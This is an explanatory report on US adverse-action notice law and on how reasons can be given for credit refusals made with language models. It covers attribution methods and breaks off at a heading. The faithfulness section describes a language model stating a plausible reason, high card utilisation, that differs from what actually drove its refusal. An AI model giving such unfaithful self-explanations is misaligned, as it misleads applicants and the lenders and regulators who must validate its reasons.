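# Legal rights to an explanation and decisions made with large language models

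## Automated decisions and the kinds of explanation they can have

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or largely makes, about a person using data about them. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to assess claims for benefits. Several laws in the United States and Europe entitle the person affected to reasons or an explanation. Lenders mostly comply by listing the data items that most affected a model's score. This works tolerably well for a model whose input is a list of named items. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes text as input, and it is much less obvious what an explanation of its output would consist of.

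Suppose someone applies for a personal loan. They have an income of 38,000 a year, have been in their current job for 14 months and owe 82% of the combined limit on their credit cards, a figure lenders call card utilisation. Their credit record shows two recent inquiries, meaning that two other lenders checked it because the applicant had asked them for credit. The applicant also submits a 300-word letter explaining a gap in work. The lender refuses the loan. The reasons it could truthfully give depend first on what kind of model processed the application.

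### A row of numbers and a page of text

Developers train a conventional scoring model on past applications and a record of who repaid, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it reliably reproduces those outcomes. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, classes such models as "classical machine learning". The model receives the applicant as one row of a table: 82, 14, 2, 38,000. Each entry is an input feature, a named item of data. The model doesn't use the letter unless somebody turns it into a column. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight, adds the results to a constant to get a total *s*, and converts *s* into a probability of default, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). The lender refuses the application if that probability is above some cut-off. Gradient-boosted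 trees replace the weighted sum with hundreds of small branching rules, which nobody can follow by eye, but they too take named columns and return one number. Both kinds of model return the same number every time they are given the same row.

Software first splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than arranging it in columns. The letter becomes roughly 400 tokens, and "82%" becomes two or three more, somewhere between the lender's instructions and the rest of the file. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, where they mix with the lists of earlier tokens. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation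 for the next token. The same process produces a refusal, a list of reasons and a polite closing line.

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* points out that a credit score estimates the chance that a borrower will default, whereas a language model's probabilities are for the next token. If a model gives the word "refuse" a probability of 70%, that does not mean the applicant has a 70% chance of defaulting. Someone would have to calibrate the model's probabilities against real repayment records before they gave any information about the risk of default.

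### Why the same file can get different answers

Token selection usually involves chance. If candidate token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, the software gives it the probability exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) and then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the verdict on the applicant is "refuse" with probability 0.55 and "approve" with probability 0.45. About 45 of every 100 runs on the same file would grant the loan. Halving the temperature shifts the split to roughly 60–40 in favour of refusal. At a temperature of zero, the more likely token should always be chosen, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the output as deterministic "at least theoretically".

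In practice, a little variation remains. An appendix to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes it to the hardware. Computers round the results of long calculations, and slightly different intermediate values on two runs give tokens slightly different scores. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text builds on that choice. According to the same appendix, Google describes its models' output as mostly deterministic, and Anthropic recommends sampling several times to check for consistency.

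It is less clear how much the outputs vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% with Meta's llama3.1-8b. Altering the prompts raised the figures to 57% and 27%, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run produced a new text. Both models are small and now old, and the measure counts differences in wording, so two refusals of the same loan count as different if they are phrased differently. Multiple-choice questions are closer to a lending decision because the answer is a single letter, so rewording can't be mistaken for a different answer. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* used them and still reported low consistency, though again for small models.

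*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran one software-testing task three times with GPT-5, whose users cannot set the temperature. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases was the same on every run for only 33 of the 43 requirements. A lender's approval rate could similarly stay steady across thousands of applications while some applications were approved on one run and rejected on another. The lender's monthly statistics would not show these changes, even though they would matter to the applicants affected.

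Hardware variation affects some files more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several kinds of processor and found that tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to the hardware, and that short answers are less affected because they contain fewer tokens that could change. A one-word verdict on a very weak or very strong application should therefore repeat quite reliably. The verdict is more likely to change when the application is borderline and the model discusses it for a page before deciding. Borderline applicants arguably also have the most to gain from knowing what decided their case.

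### Four uses of a language model in a decision

A lender can use a language model at four points in the lending process, and what there is to explain depends on where the lender uses it.

The most limited use of a language model is drafting the refusal letter. A conventional scorer has already refused the applicant, and an attribution method has ranked the reasons. The language model then turns the reason codes into readable prose. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* calls it in this role "a rendering engine, not a decision engine". The lender still needs to check that the finished letter matches the codes.

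In a more involved use, the language model reads the applicant's letter and extracts data for a separate scorer. The data may be a set of named fields, such as the length of the gap and its cause. The scorer then still works from a table, although one of the columns may now contain a misreading. The data may instead be an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a whole, which the lender adds to the ordinary columns. The chapter describes embeddings of 384 or 768 numbers and leaves open whether they are compatible with US rules on refusal letters, since that depends on whether the lender can explain what the embedding contributed. Telling an applicant that one of these numbers was too low would probably not help them.

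A language model may recommend an outcome to a person. For example, a credit officer sees "refuse: high utilisation, unstable employment" and decides whether to sign. An explanation then has to cover both the model and the officer, and an outsider can rarely tell how much the officer contributed. In the remaining case, the language model makes the decision alone.

Surveys rarely use these categories, so how common each use is has to be inferred from several sources. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI in credit risk and underwriting, with more in pilots than in full deployment. That figure combines language models with classical scorers. Two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, asked specifically about AI agents, which are systems that take several steps on their own toward a goal, usually with a language model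 choosing the steps. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents take actions such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. These results cover all of finance, including insurers and investment firms, but they suggest that AI commonly recommends decisions and still rarely makes them alone.

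Reports from the United States are consistent with this. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft the memos that loan officers read, often without updating their own rules. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that AI agents at First Internet Bank of Indiana cut the compliance review of an application for a government-backed small-business loan from 8–10 hours to less than one. Mortgage lenders use agents to shorten applications and handle routine servicing, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026).

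Affirm, which lends to shoppers at checkout, seems closer to letting its system decide without a person. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026) reports that the company now uses a real-time underwriting model that approves some people its older models would have declined. The new model is built on the transformer, the network design that language models also use. Transformers can also process sequences of payments, so Affirm's system is not necessarily a language model.

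*Large Language Models for Credit Risk* argues that language models should not yet replace existing credit-scoring models, for two reasons. The first is that gradient boosting already makes good use of tabular credit data. The second is that a US bank has to validate the models it relies on, and should not use a model in credit decisions if it cannot explain that model to its own validators. Better language models weaken the first reason but do not affect the second.

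The evidence on hiring is thinner. The figure in O'Bannon's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) could cover any use from wording an advertisement to rejecting a candidate. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports from the survey that employers increasingly use AI to filter applications and hold first interviews, and that more than half have added an extra interview with a human. Greenhouse also surveyed 2,832 job seekers, who said they would accept an AI interview only with human review and clear rules, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). A person may still have made the decision when a candidate is rejected without a conversation. But filtering software can make decisions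 as well as recommendations, because if recruiters look only at the candidates it lets through, the software alone has rejected the rest.

### Four kinds of explanation

Once there is a refusal to explain, there are broadly four kinds of thing one could offer the applicant.

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output, often using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The shares are relative to a baseline, a reference case such as the average approved applicant. An explanation might read: "Card utilisation accounts for half of the difference between your score and that of the average approved applicant." When the inputs are the tokens of a letter, the shares are assigned to words and parts of words.

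A counterfactual explanation describes how the data would have had to differ for the decision to change, for instance "we would have approved the loan if your card utilisation had been below 50%". It does not reveal how the model works. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, so someone has to choose which one to give.

A stated rationale gives reasons in words. A language model's stated rationale for its own output is called a self-explanation. The model may give it in the chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, or afterwards on request. A typical example is "The applicant's high balances and short time in the job point to financial strain." Self-explanations are very easy to produce and look just like what a human underwriter would write. But the model generates them token by token, like the rest of its output, and nothing in that process guarantees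 that they describe the computation that led to the decision.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a model's internal computation by looking for patterns in its activations that they can match to concepts, called features, and tracing how these affect the output. In the applicant's case, they might find that a feature associated with unstable employment became active over the third paragraph of the letter, and that suppressing it turned the refusal into an approval.

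### Faithful and plausible

All four can convince the reader without being true. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right. Suppose the language model would have approved the loan but for one sentence in the letter about an illness, and then writes that card utilisation was too high. Any credit officer would find that explanation plausible, but it is not faithful. If clumsy punctuation in the letter had instead decided the outcome, an explanation saying so would be faithful, but hardly anyone would believe it.

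*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the training of language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that researchers have made this worse by evaluating self-explanations mostly for plausibility. The two properties need not conflict. *LExT* (2025) scored several models on both, using medical questions, and found that Llama and Gemma did comparatively well on the two together, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron did badly. These results compare averages between models, so an applicant with a single refusal letter learns little from them.

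Faithfulness is harder to test than plausibility, which can be tested by asking readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. Each proxy rests on its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The thesis therefore treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. This gives lenders an incentive to test plausibility because it is easier, even though it is the wrong property to measure.

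### Three questions for any explanation

The first of three questions to ask about every method is whether its explanation is faithful, meaning true of the particular run that produced the refusal. High credit utilisation may generally lower scores but have nothing to do with why this applicant was refused. If a second run on the same file would have approved the loan, an explanation drawn from that run describes a different decision.

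Explanations also differ in how specific they are to the person. "You did not meet our lending criteria" is true of everyone the lender has turned down. Naming the 82% is better, and when the lender uses a language model, a specific explanation may need to cite a passage of the letter.

The last question is whether the person can use the explanation to correct or contest the result. Correcting means showing that a fact is wrong, for example that the software read a four-month gap in work as fourteen months. Contesting means accepting the facts but disputing how the lender judged them, for example by objecting that an illness should not have counted. The applicant can do either only if the explanation identifies something they can recognise. An explanation that internal feature 48,211 was active over the third paragraph could be true and specific to the applicant but still give them no idea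 how to respond.

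## Reasons for refusing credit under United States law

Two federal statutes require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to entitle refused applicants to the reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the files and scores that credit bureaus sell, and requires further disclosures from lenders that have relied on them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules for ECOA, called Regulation B, and publishes an official commentary on them.

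The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a since-withdrawn policy statement, describes the purposes of the notice. A federal appeals court reasoned in 2004 that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. A 1976 Senate report put more weight on education, since applicants who know the reasons can try to improve their credit standing or get the lender to correct its mistake if it acted on wrong or inadequate information. Applicants therefore need reasons that are true and that they can act on, but Regulation B is much stricter about whether the reasons are true.

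### When a lender owes a notice

A creditor must send an adverse action notice when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that changes of terms that affect all or nearly all of a class of accounts are not adverse actions. A bank that raises the interest rate on every card of one type therefore does not have to give cardholders reasons under this rule.

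The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the section of Regulation B on notices, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. The lender also has 30 days to give notice after refusing an incomplete application or taking adverse action on an existing account. If it makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, and the applicant does not accept it, the lender must send the notice within 90 days of the counteroffer. A lender that combines the counteroffer and the notice in one letter does not need to send a second.

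When someone asks informally what they might be able to borrow, a lender may treat the request as an inquiry and describe its loan programmes. But if it says that it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy, it has denied an application and must give the person notice. A chatbot on the lender's website that gave the same answer would presumably create the same duty. A lender without enough data to decide may refuse an application as incomplete. If it has enough data and refuses, it must give the real reasons and cannot cite the missing item.

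The lender must give notice in writing. The notice must include the action taken, the lender's name and address, the statutory ban on discrimination and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance. The lender must also either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the notice doesn't include the reasons, the applicant must ask within 60 days to learn them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

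The rules differ for small lenders and business borrowers. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year may give all the required notices and reasons orally. A business with revenue of up to $1 million gets nearly the same protection as a consumer, but the lender may tell it of the refusal orally. The lender must tell a larger business the outcome within a reasonable time, but must give written reasons only if the business requests them in writing within 60 days.

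### Specific and principal reasons

Regulation B requires a lender to give its principal reasons for refusing credit, and those reasons must be "specific", so a lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach the passing score. How much detail the lender must give depends on what it considered. In an example from the regulation's appendix, which the CFPB's 2023 circular repeats, a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the broader "insufficient credit references" on the CFPB's sample form.

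A principal reason is one of the main factors that led to the decision. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not set a number of reasons, but the agency thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so four is the customary limit, though not a legal one.

The commentary also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. In a scoring model, a factor is much the same as an input feature. The lender may not cite a factor that its system did not score, and it may not leave out one that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score enough to matter, the notice must include "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. A lender that automatically refuses credit on some ground, such as a past bankruptcy, must name that ground.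 In the terms introduced earlier, the law requires a faithful explanation, so a plausible but unfaithful one breaks the rule.

However, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, it can write "length of residence" instead of the fuller "too short a period of residence". For the loan applicant with 14 months in the job, "time in current job" would be enough. The lender does not have to add that 14 months was too short, or even that its file contains the figure 14. If a clerk had typed 4 by mistake, the applicant would receive the same words and have no particular reason to suspect an error. Applicants can learn from the notice where to look for a mistake but not whether there is one, which falls somewhat short of the aim set out in the Senate report.

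### Choosing the reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard is a simple scoring model that awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Low card utilisation, for example, earns more points than high utilisation. Most applicants who fail have lost points on several factors, so the lender needs a way to decide which factors were the principal reasons for the refusal.

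The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons, though it does not require any particular method. In both, the lender calculates how far the applicant's points on each factor fall below an average for that factor. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons for refusal. One method uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

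Suppose the loan applicant scores 20 points for card utilisation, 25 for time in the job, 30 for recent inquiries and 40 for income.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 55 | 35 | 35 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 40 | 15 | 42 | 17 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 35 | 5 | 33 | 3 |
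| Income | 40 | 50 | 10 | 48 | 8 |
| Total | 115 | 180 | 65 | 158 | 43 |

The applicant's main problem is card utilisation, by a wide margin, when the comparison is with people who only just passed, but it is time in the job when the comparison is with all applicants. The applicant, the scorecard and the refusal are the same in both calculations. The main problem changes almost entirely because the comparison figure for utilisation falls from 55 in the first calculation to 35 in the second. People who narrowly pass tend to have their card balances under control, but applicants in general often don't, so an applicant with high balances stands out much less in the wider group.

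Both methods are feature attribution, written into guidance. Let *p*ᵢ be the applicant's points on factor *i* and *b*ᵢ the average points of the comparison group. The shortfall on that factor is *d*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ. Because a scorecard only adds, the shortfalls add up to the whole gap between the two totals:

Σ*d*ᵢ = Σ*b*ᵢ − Σ*p*ᵢ

That gives 35 + 15 + 5 + 10 = 65 = 180 − 115 with the first comparison group and 15 + 17 + 3 + 8 = 43 = 158 − 115 with the second, so the factors' shares add up to the whole gap in both cases. Utilisation accounts for 54% of the gap with the first group and 35% with the second. Attribution researchers call the comparison group the baseline. Shapley values, a method from game theory, would give the same shares on a purely additive model like this one.

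Both answers are correct, but to different questions. An applicant who still wants a loan probably cares more about what separates them from people who narrowly got one. Even so, fixing the top reason might not be enough. If this applicant raised their utilisation points all the way to 55, their total would be 150, well short of the pass mark. Regulation B does not require the lender to say what would have been enough.

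A cautious lender could list every factor if the scorecard has only four and the notice has room for four reasons. With fifteen factors, the baseline could determine which ones appear in the notice. The lender chooses the baseline and does not have to disclose that choice in the notice. The lender may also calculate the averages when it develops the system, so the comparison group can be years out of date.

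The commentary accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either official method. This standard is rather loose, because the two methods can disagree about the most important reason, as they do here. A new attribution method could rank either utilisation or time in the job first and still match one of them.

### When the lender used a credit report

The FCRA requires notice when someone takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. ECOA requires notice only from creditors, but the FCRA also requires it from employers, landlords and insurers who use these reports. An employer who rejects a candidate based on a background report must therefore disclose information about the report, but need not explain the whole decision.

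If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Under the statute's definition, quoted in the CFPB's 2023 circular, these factors are listed in order of their effect on the score. This ranking is a form of attribution applied to the credit bureau's scoring model. There are at most four key factors, or five if one is the number of inquiries. The lender must also identify the agency that supplied the report. According to a compliance summary on regalert.today, the lender must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and notify the applicant of the right to a free copy of the report.

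A lender cannot satisfy ECOA by passing on the bureau's key factors, since they explain the bureau's score and not the lender's decision. The bureau may have marked the applicant down mainly for high balances, while the lender refused mainly because the applicant had been in their job too briefly, which the bureau's score might not include. Disclosing that the lender consulted a report is not enough either. If the lender refused because of overdue debts in the report, the notice has to name the overdue debts. The CFPB's sample forms have space for both the lender's reasons and the bureau's key factors, so the applicant may receive two lists in one letter.

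Under the FCRA, a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. The applicant's own letter about the gap in work is not a consumer report, so a refusal based on the letter alone would not trigger the FCRA's disclosures. ECOA would still require the lender to give its reasons.

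### The CFPB on complex models

The CFPB's 2020 blog post *Innovation spotlight* was mostly encouraging about machine learning in credit decisions. It argued that the rules had enough "built-in flexibility" for such models. A lender need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness or choose its reasons from a fixed list. But the agency found it unclear how to apply the two official methods, which date from 1982, to newer models. It was also unsure how accurate explanation methods were, particularly for deep learning, and how lenders could describe unfamiliar data in a way consumers would understand. It wanted to explore these questions with the industry, and invited lenders to try new disclosures under programmes that offered some legal protection.

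The CFPB took a much firmer position in its 2022 circular. It said that ECOA does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if that means the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the agency wrote that attribution and similar techniques applied after the fact only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not say how to validate them or how large an error it would tolerate.

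The 2023 circular warned lenders, who often work from the checklist on the CFPB's sample forms, against ticking the closest item when it is not the true reason. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender believes that the profession matters only because of what it pays. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely need to name the type of shop or goods. The circular cites a 2008 lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit limited customers' credit lines partly because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

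### What still applies in 2026

Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025; CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 65 other documents withdrawn with them (NCLC, 2025). The agency explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was also cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think that anyone's reliance on non-binding documents was a reason to keep them. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said that it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

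The withdrawal had a limited effect on the law. The circulars were never binding on lenders, as the 2023 one stated, and their main conclusions rest on Regulation B and the commentary, which remain. A lender whose model is too opaque to yield accurate reasons still breaks the rule, because the rule has no exception for opaque models. However, lenders no longer have an official statement that they must validate their explanation methods, or the circulars' examples about professions and shopping.

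Enforcement probably changed more, since the CFPB is now less likely to bring a case. State attorneys general and the banking regulators can still act, and NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. The CFPB's archived post from 2020 still carries a later banner saying that the post is incomplete and that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons. The banner refers readers to the withdrawn 2022 circular for details.

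Regulation B changed in 2026, but apparently not in its treatment of notices. According to the CFPB's summary of its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the amendments cover three other areas. The rule removes liability for disparate impact, which occurs when practices that are neutral on their face have discriminatory effects. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that the rule was published on April 22 and took effect on July 21. KPMG (2026) describes a second rule from the same period, which reduces the data that lenders must collect on small-business lending.

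Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations had sued the CFPB over the same three amendments on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. Applicants will be entitled to the same reasons whoever wins, but the outcome could affect how much those reasons matter. Without disparate-impact claims, a refused applicant who suspects discrimination under ECOA has to show that the lender treated them differently on a prohibited ground, and the lender's stated reasons are an obvious place to look for evidence.

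Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described his November 16 speech, *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), as his fourth devoted exclusively to AI in a year. Two days later, PYMNTS reported a warning from Barr that rent and employment records used in underwriting can serve as proxies for unfair lending, presumably because they correlate with characteristics such as race. An adverse action notice would not reveal such a proxy. A lender could accurately state "time in current job" as a reason, and the applicant would still not learn whether the lender's use of job histories disadvantaged a particular group.

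### When a language model has read the letter

Suppose a language model reads the whole file, including the 300-word letter about the gap in work, and the lender refuses the loan. The commentary has separate rules for scoring systems and for what it calls judgmental systems, in which a person assesses the application. The reasons for refusal must come from the factors a scoring system scored or, in a judgmental system, from the factors in the record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. If a lender uses both systems, the reasons come from whichever part the applicant failed. If the score is borderline and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both parts, still with about four in total.

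These rules work reasonably well when the language model has only a supporting role. If the model drafts the letter explaining a scorecard's decision, the reasons come from the scorecard, and the lender has to make sure that the model does not replace "time in current job" with the vaguer "employment concerns". If the model extracts the length of an employment gap for a separate scorer, that length is a factor like any other.

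The reasons for a refusal are harder to identify when the model recommends it and a credit officer signs it. If the officer has read only a two-line summary, reasons drawn from that summary could omit factors that affected the model's recommendation. But the general rule concerns the factors that the creditor considered, and the creditor is the company, not the officer, so the factors that affected the recommendation arguably count as well.

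If a language model decides alone, there are no points for each factor and no person who reviewed the file. The lender must still give the principal reasons, because the duty applies to creditors whatever tools they use. The phrase "actually considered" also becomes harder to interpret. A lender can ask a credit officer which parts of the file they looked at, but a language model processes every token, including the greeting and the spelling mistakes, so in a loose sense it has considered everything. The phrase is useful here only if it means the factors that affected the outcome.

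The lender therefore has to find out which facts in the file made a difference, and rank them. The two official methods don't carry over directly, because there is no average letter to compare with the applicant's. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted, so the applicant has no right to an account of the network's layers. But the lender still has to know which factors counted in order to name the right ones. Asking the model would not settle that, because its explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision.

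Once the lender has found a factor in the letter, it has to name that factor specifically. "Information in your letter" would probably fail for the same reason as "purchasing history". "The illness you gave as the reason for your gap in work" would identify the factor and give the applicant something to contest.

The notice has to explain the action the lender took, so a lender would be wise to keep a record of the run that produced the refusal. If the model was 55% likely to refuse and the software drew the verdict at random, the refusal was partly due to chance, and the commentary has no category for that.

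A lender may also want to withhold the true reason for a refusal. An applicant explaining a gap in work might mention that part of their income comes from a public assistance programme, which ECOA forbids lenders to hold against them. If that sentence led the model to refuse credit, the lender could not give an accurate notice without admitting unlawful discrimination. A notice listing only card utilisation and time in the job would look normal, and the applicant could not tell from it that the lender had left out the reason that mattered.

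## How feature attribution produces reasons

A lender with a scorecard can find its principal reasons by subtraction, because a scorecard only adds up points. With gradient-boosted trees, one tree might count high card utilisation against an applicant only if they have also changed jobs recently, so utilisation has no fixed number of points to subtract. A lender using such a model has to run a separate attribution method on it, and then turn what may be hundreds of numbers into about four lines on an adverse action notice.

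### From a score to a line on a notice

Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, an undated page written before the end of 2024, describes how the US lending company produces reasons for declining applicants. For every applicant its models decline, Upstart computes SHAP values, which measure how far each input feature pushed that person's predicted risk up or down. Many inputs record nearly the same thing, so the company combines their values within predefined groups. It then ranks the groups by how much they hurt the applicant and takes the reasons from the highest-ranked groups.

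Suppose a model estimates our loan applicant's risk of default at 24%, compared with 8% for the baseline. The attributions then have to account for the difference of 16 percentage points.

| Group | Attributions of the input features (percentage points) | Total | Line on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | Utilisation 5, cards near their limit 2 | 7 | Card balances too high for your limits |
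| Inquiries | Past six months 2, days with an inquiry 2, total on file 1 | 5 | Number of recent inquiries |
| Employment | Time in current job 4 | 4 | Time in current job |
| Income | Income 1 | 1 | Income insufficient for amount requested |
| Credit history | Age of oldest account −1 | −1 | None |

Time in the job has the second-largest attribution of any single input, but it falls to third once the lender adds up the attributions of the three inquiry counts. The age of the oldest account helped the applicant, so it cannot be a reason for refusal.

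The phrases in the last column are reason codes, standard wordings that the lender links to each group in advance. A lender can take them from the CFPB's sample forms or write its own. Blattner, Stark and colleagues note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) that lenders often group inputs even with logistic regression, because the resulting statements mean more to applicants. They also ask how much information a lender loses when it compresses hundreds or thousands of inputs into four codes.

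Upstart makes two further checks. It compares the direction stated in the sentence with the applicant's data, because a complex model can mark somebody down for having low balances, which would make "balances too high" false. It also checks whether the data were missing. If an applicant left out their savings and the omission counted against them, the notice cites a lack of information about savings rather than insufficient savings. Upstart also planned to have a language model draft the sentence for each group and a person revise it, though the reasons would still come from the credit model.

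### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a model's predictions. Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. In a credit model, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The share of input *j* is

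φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and S is any set of inputs that leaves out *j*, including the empty set. The sum runs over all such sets, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term *v*(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have baseline values, so the second bracket is the change in output when *j* switches from its baseline value to the applicant's. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). If the inputs switch one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S switch before *j*. The Shapley value of *j* is the average change in output from switching *j*, over all possible orders.

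Take a lender that refuses a loan only if card utilisation is high and time in the job is short. Count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and let the baseline be someone with low utilisation and a long time in the job. Switching over just one of the two inputs changes nothing, so *v* is 0 for the empty set, for utilisation alone and for job tenure alone. It is 1 only for both together. With two inputs, each weight is ½, and utilisation's share is

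½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

The same calculation gives job tenure the other half, and the two shares add up to 1, which is the whole difference between refusal and approval.

A model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets of inputs, so software usually approximates the Shapley values or uses a shortcut that suits the model. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by a team at the bank Wells Fargo, recommends a version called Baseline Shapley for adverse action notices. This version takes all its baseline values from one reference applicant and requires only repeated runs of the model. The team found that attributing a decision to individual inputs is straightforward for additive models but not when inputs interact.

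### LIME and integrated gradients

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which looks only at the model's behaviour near the applicant. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, counting the closest copies most. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. LIME does not need a comparison group, but somebody has to decide how much the copies may differ from the original. In the two-input example, an applicant with very high utilisation and a very short time in the job might get zero for both inputs, because the model would still refuse every altered copy.

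Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), suit neural networks, whose output usually changes smoothly as the inputs change. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the applicant *x* and measures along the way how steeply the output *f* responds to each input:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ⱼ ] dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The integral is the average slope along the path, and multiplying it by the input's change from the baseline gives that input's contribution. As with Shapley values, the contributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). The method is of little use for boosted trees because their output changes in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

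### Different rules, same shares

The lender's rule could instead refuse applicants if utilisation is high *or* time in the job is short. For the applicant with both problems, whichever input switches first causes the refusal and the other adds nothing, so each again gets half. The applicant could have got the loan under the original rule by fixing either problem but would have to fix both under the new one, yet the two notices would be identical. A list of shares cannot show whether inputs mattered separately or only in combination. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledged in its conclusion that integrated gradients do not address interactions between inputs.

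### Baselines and linked inputs

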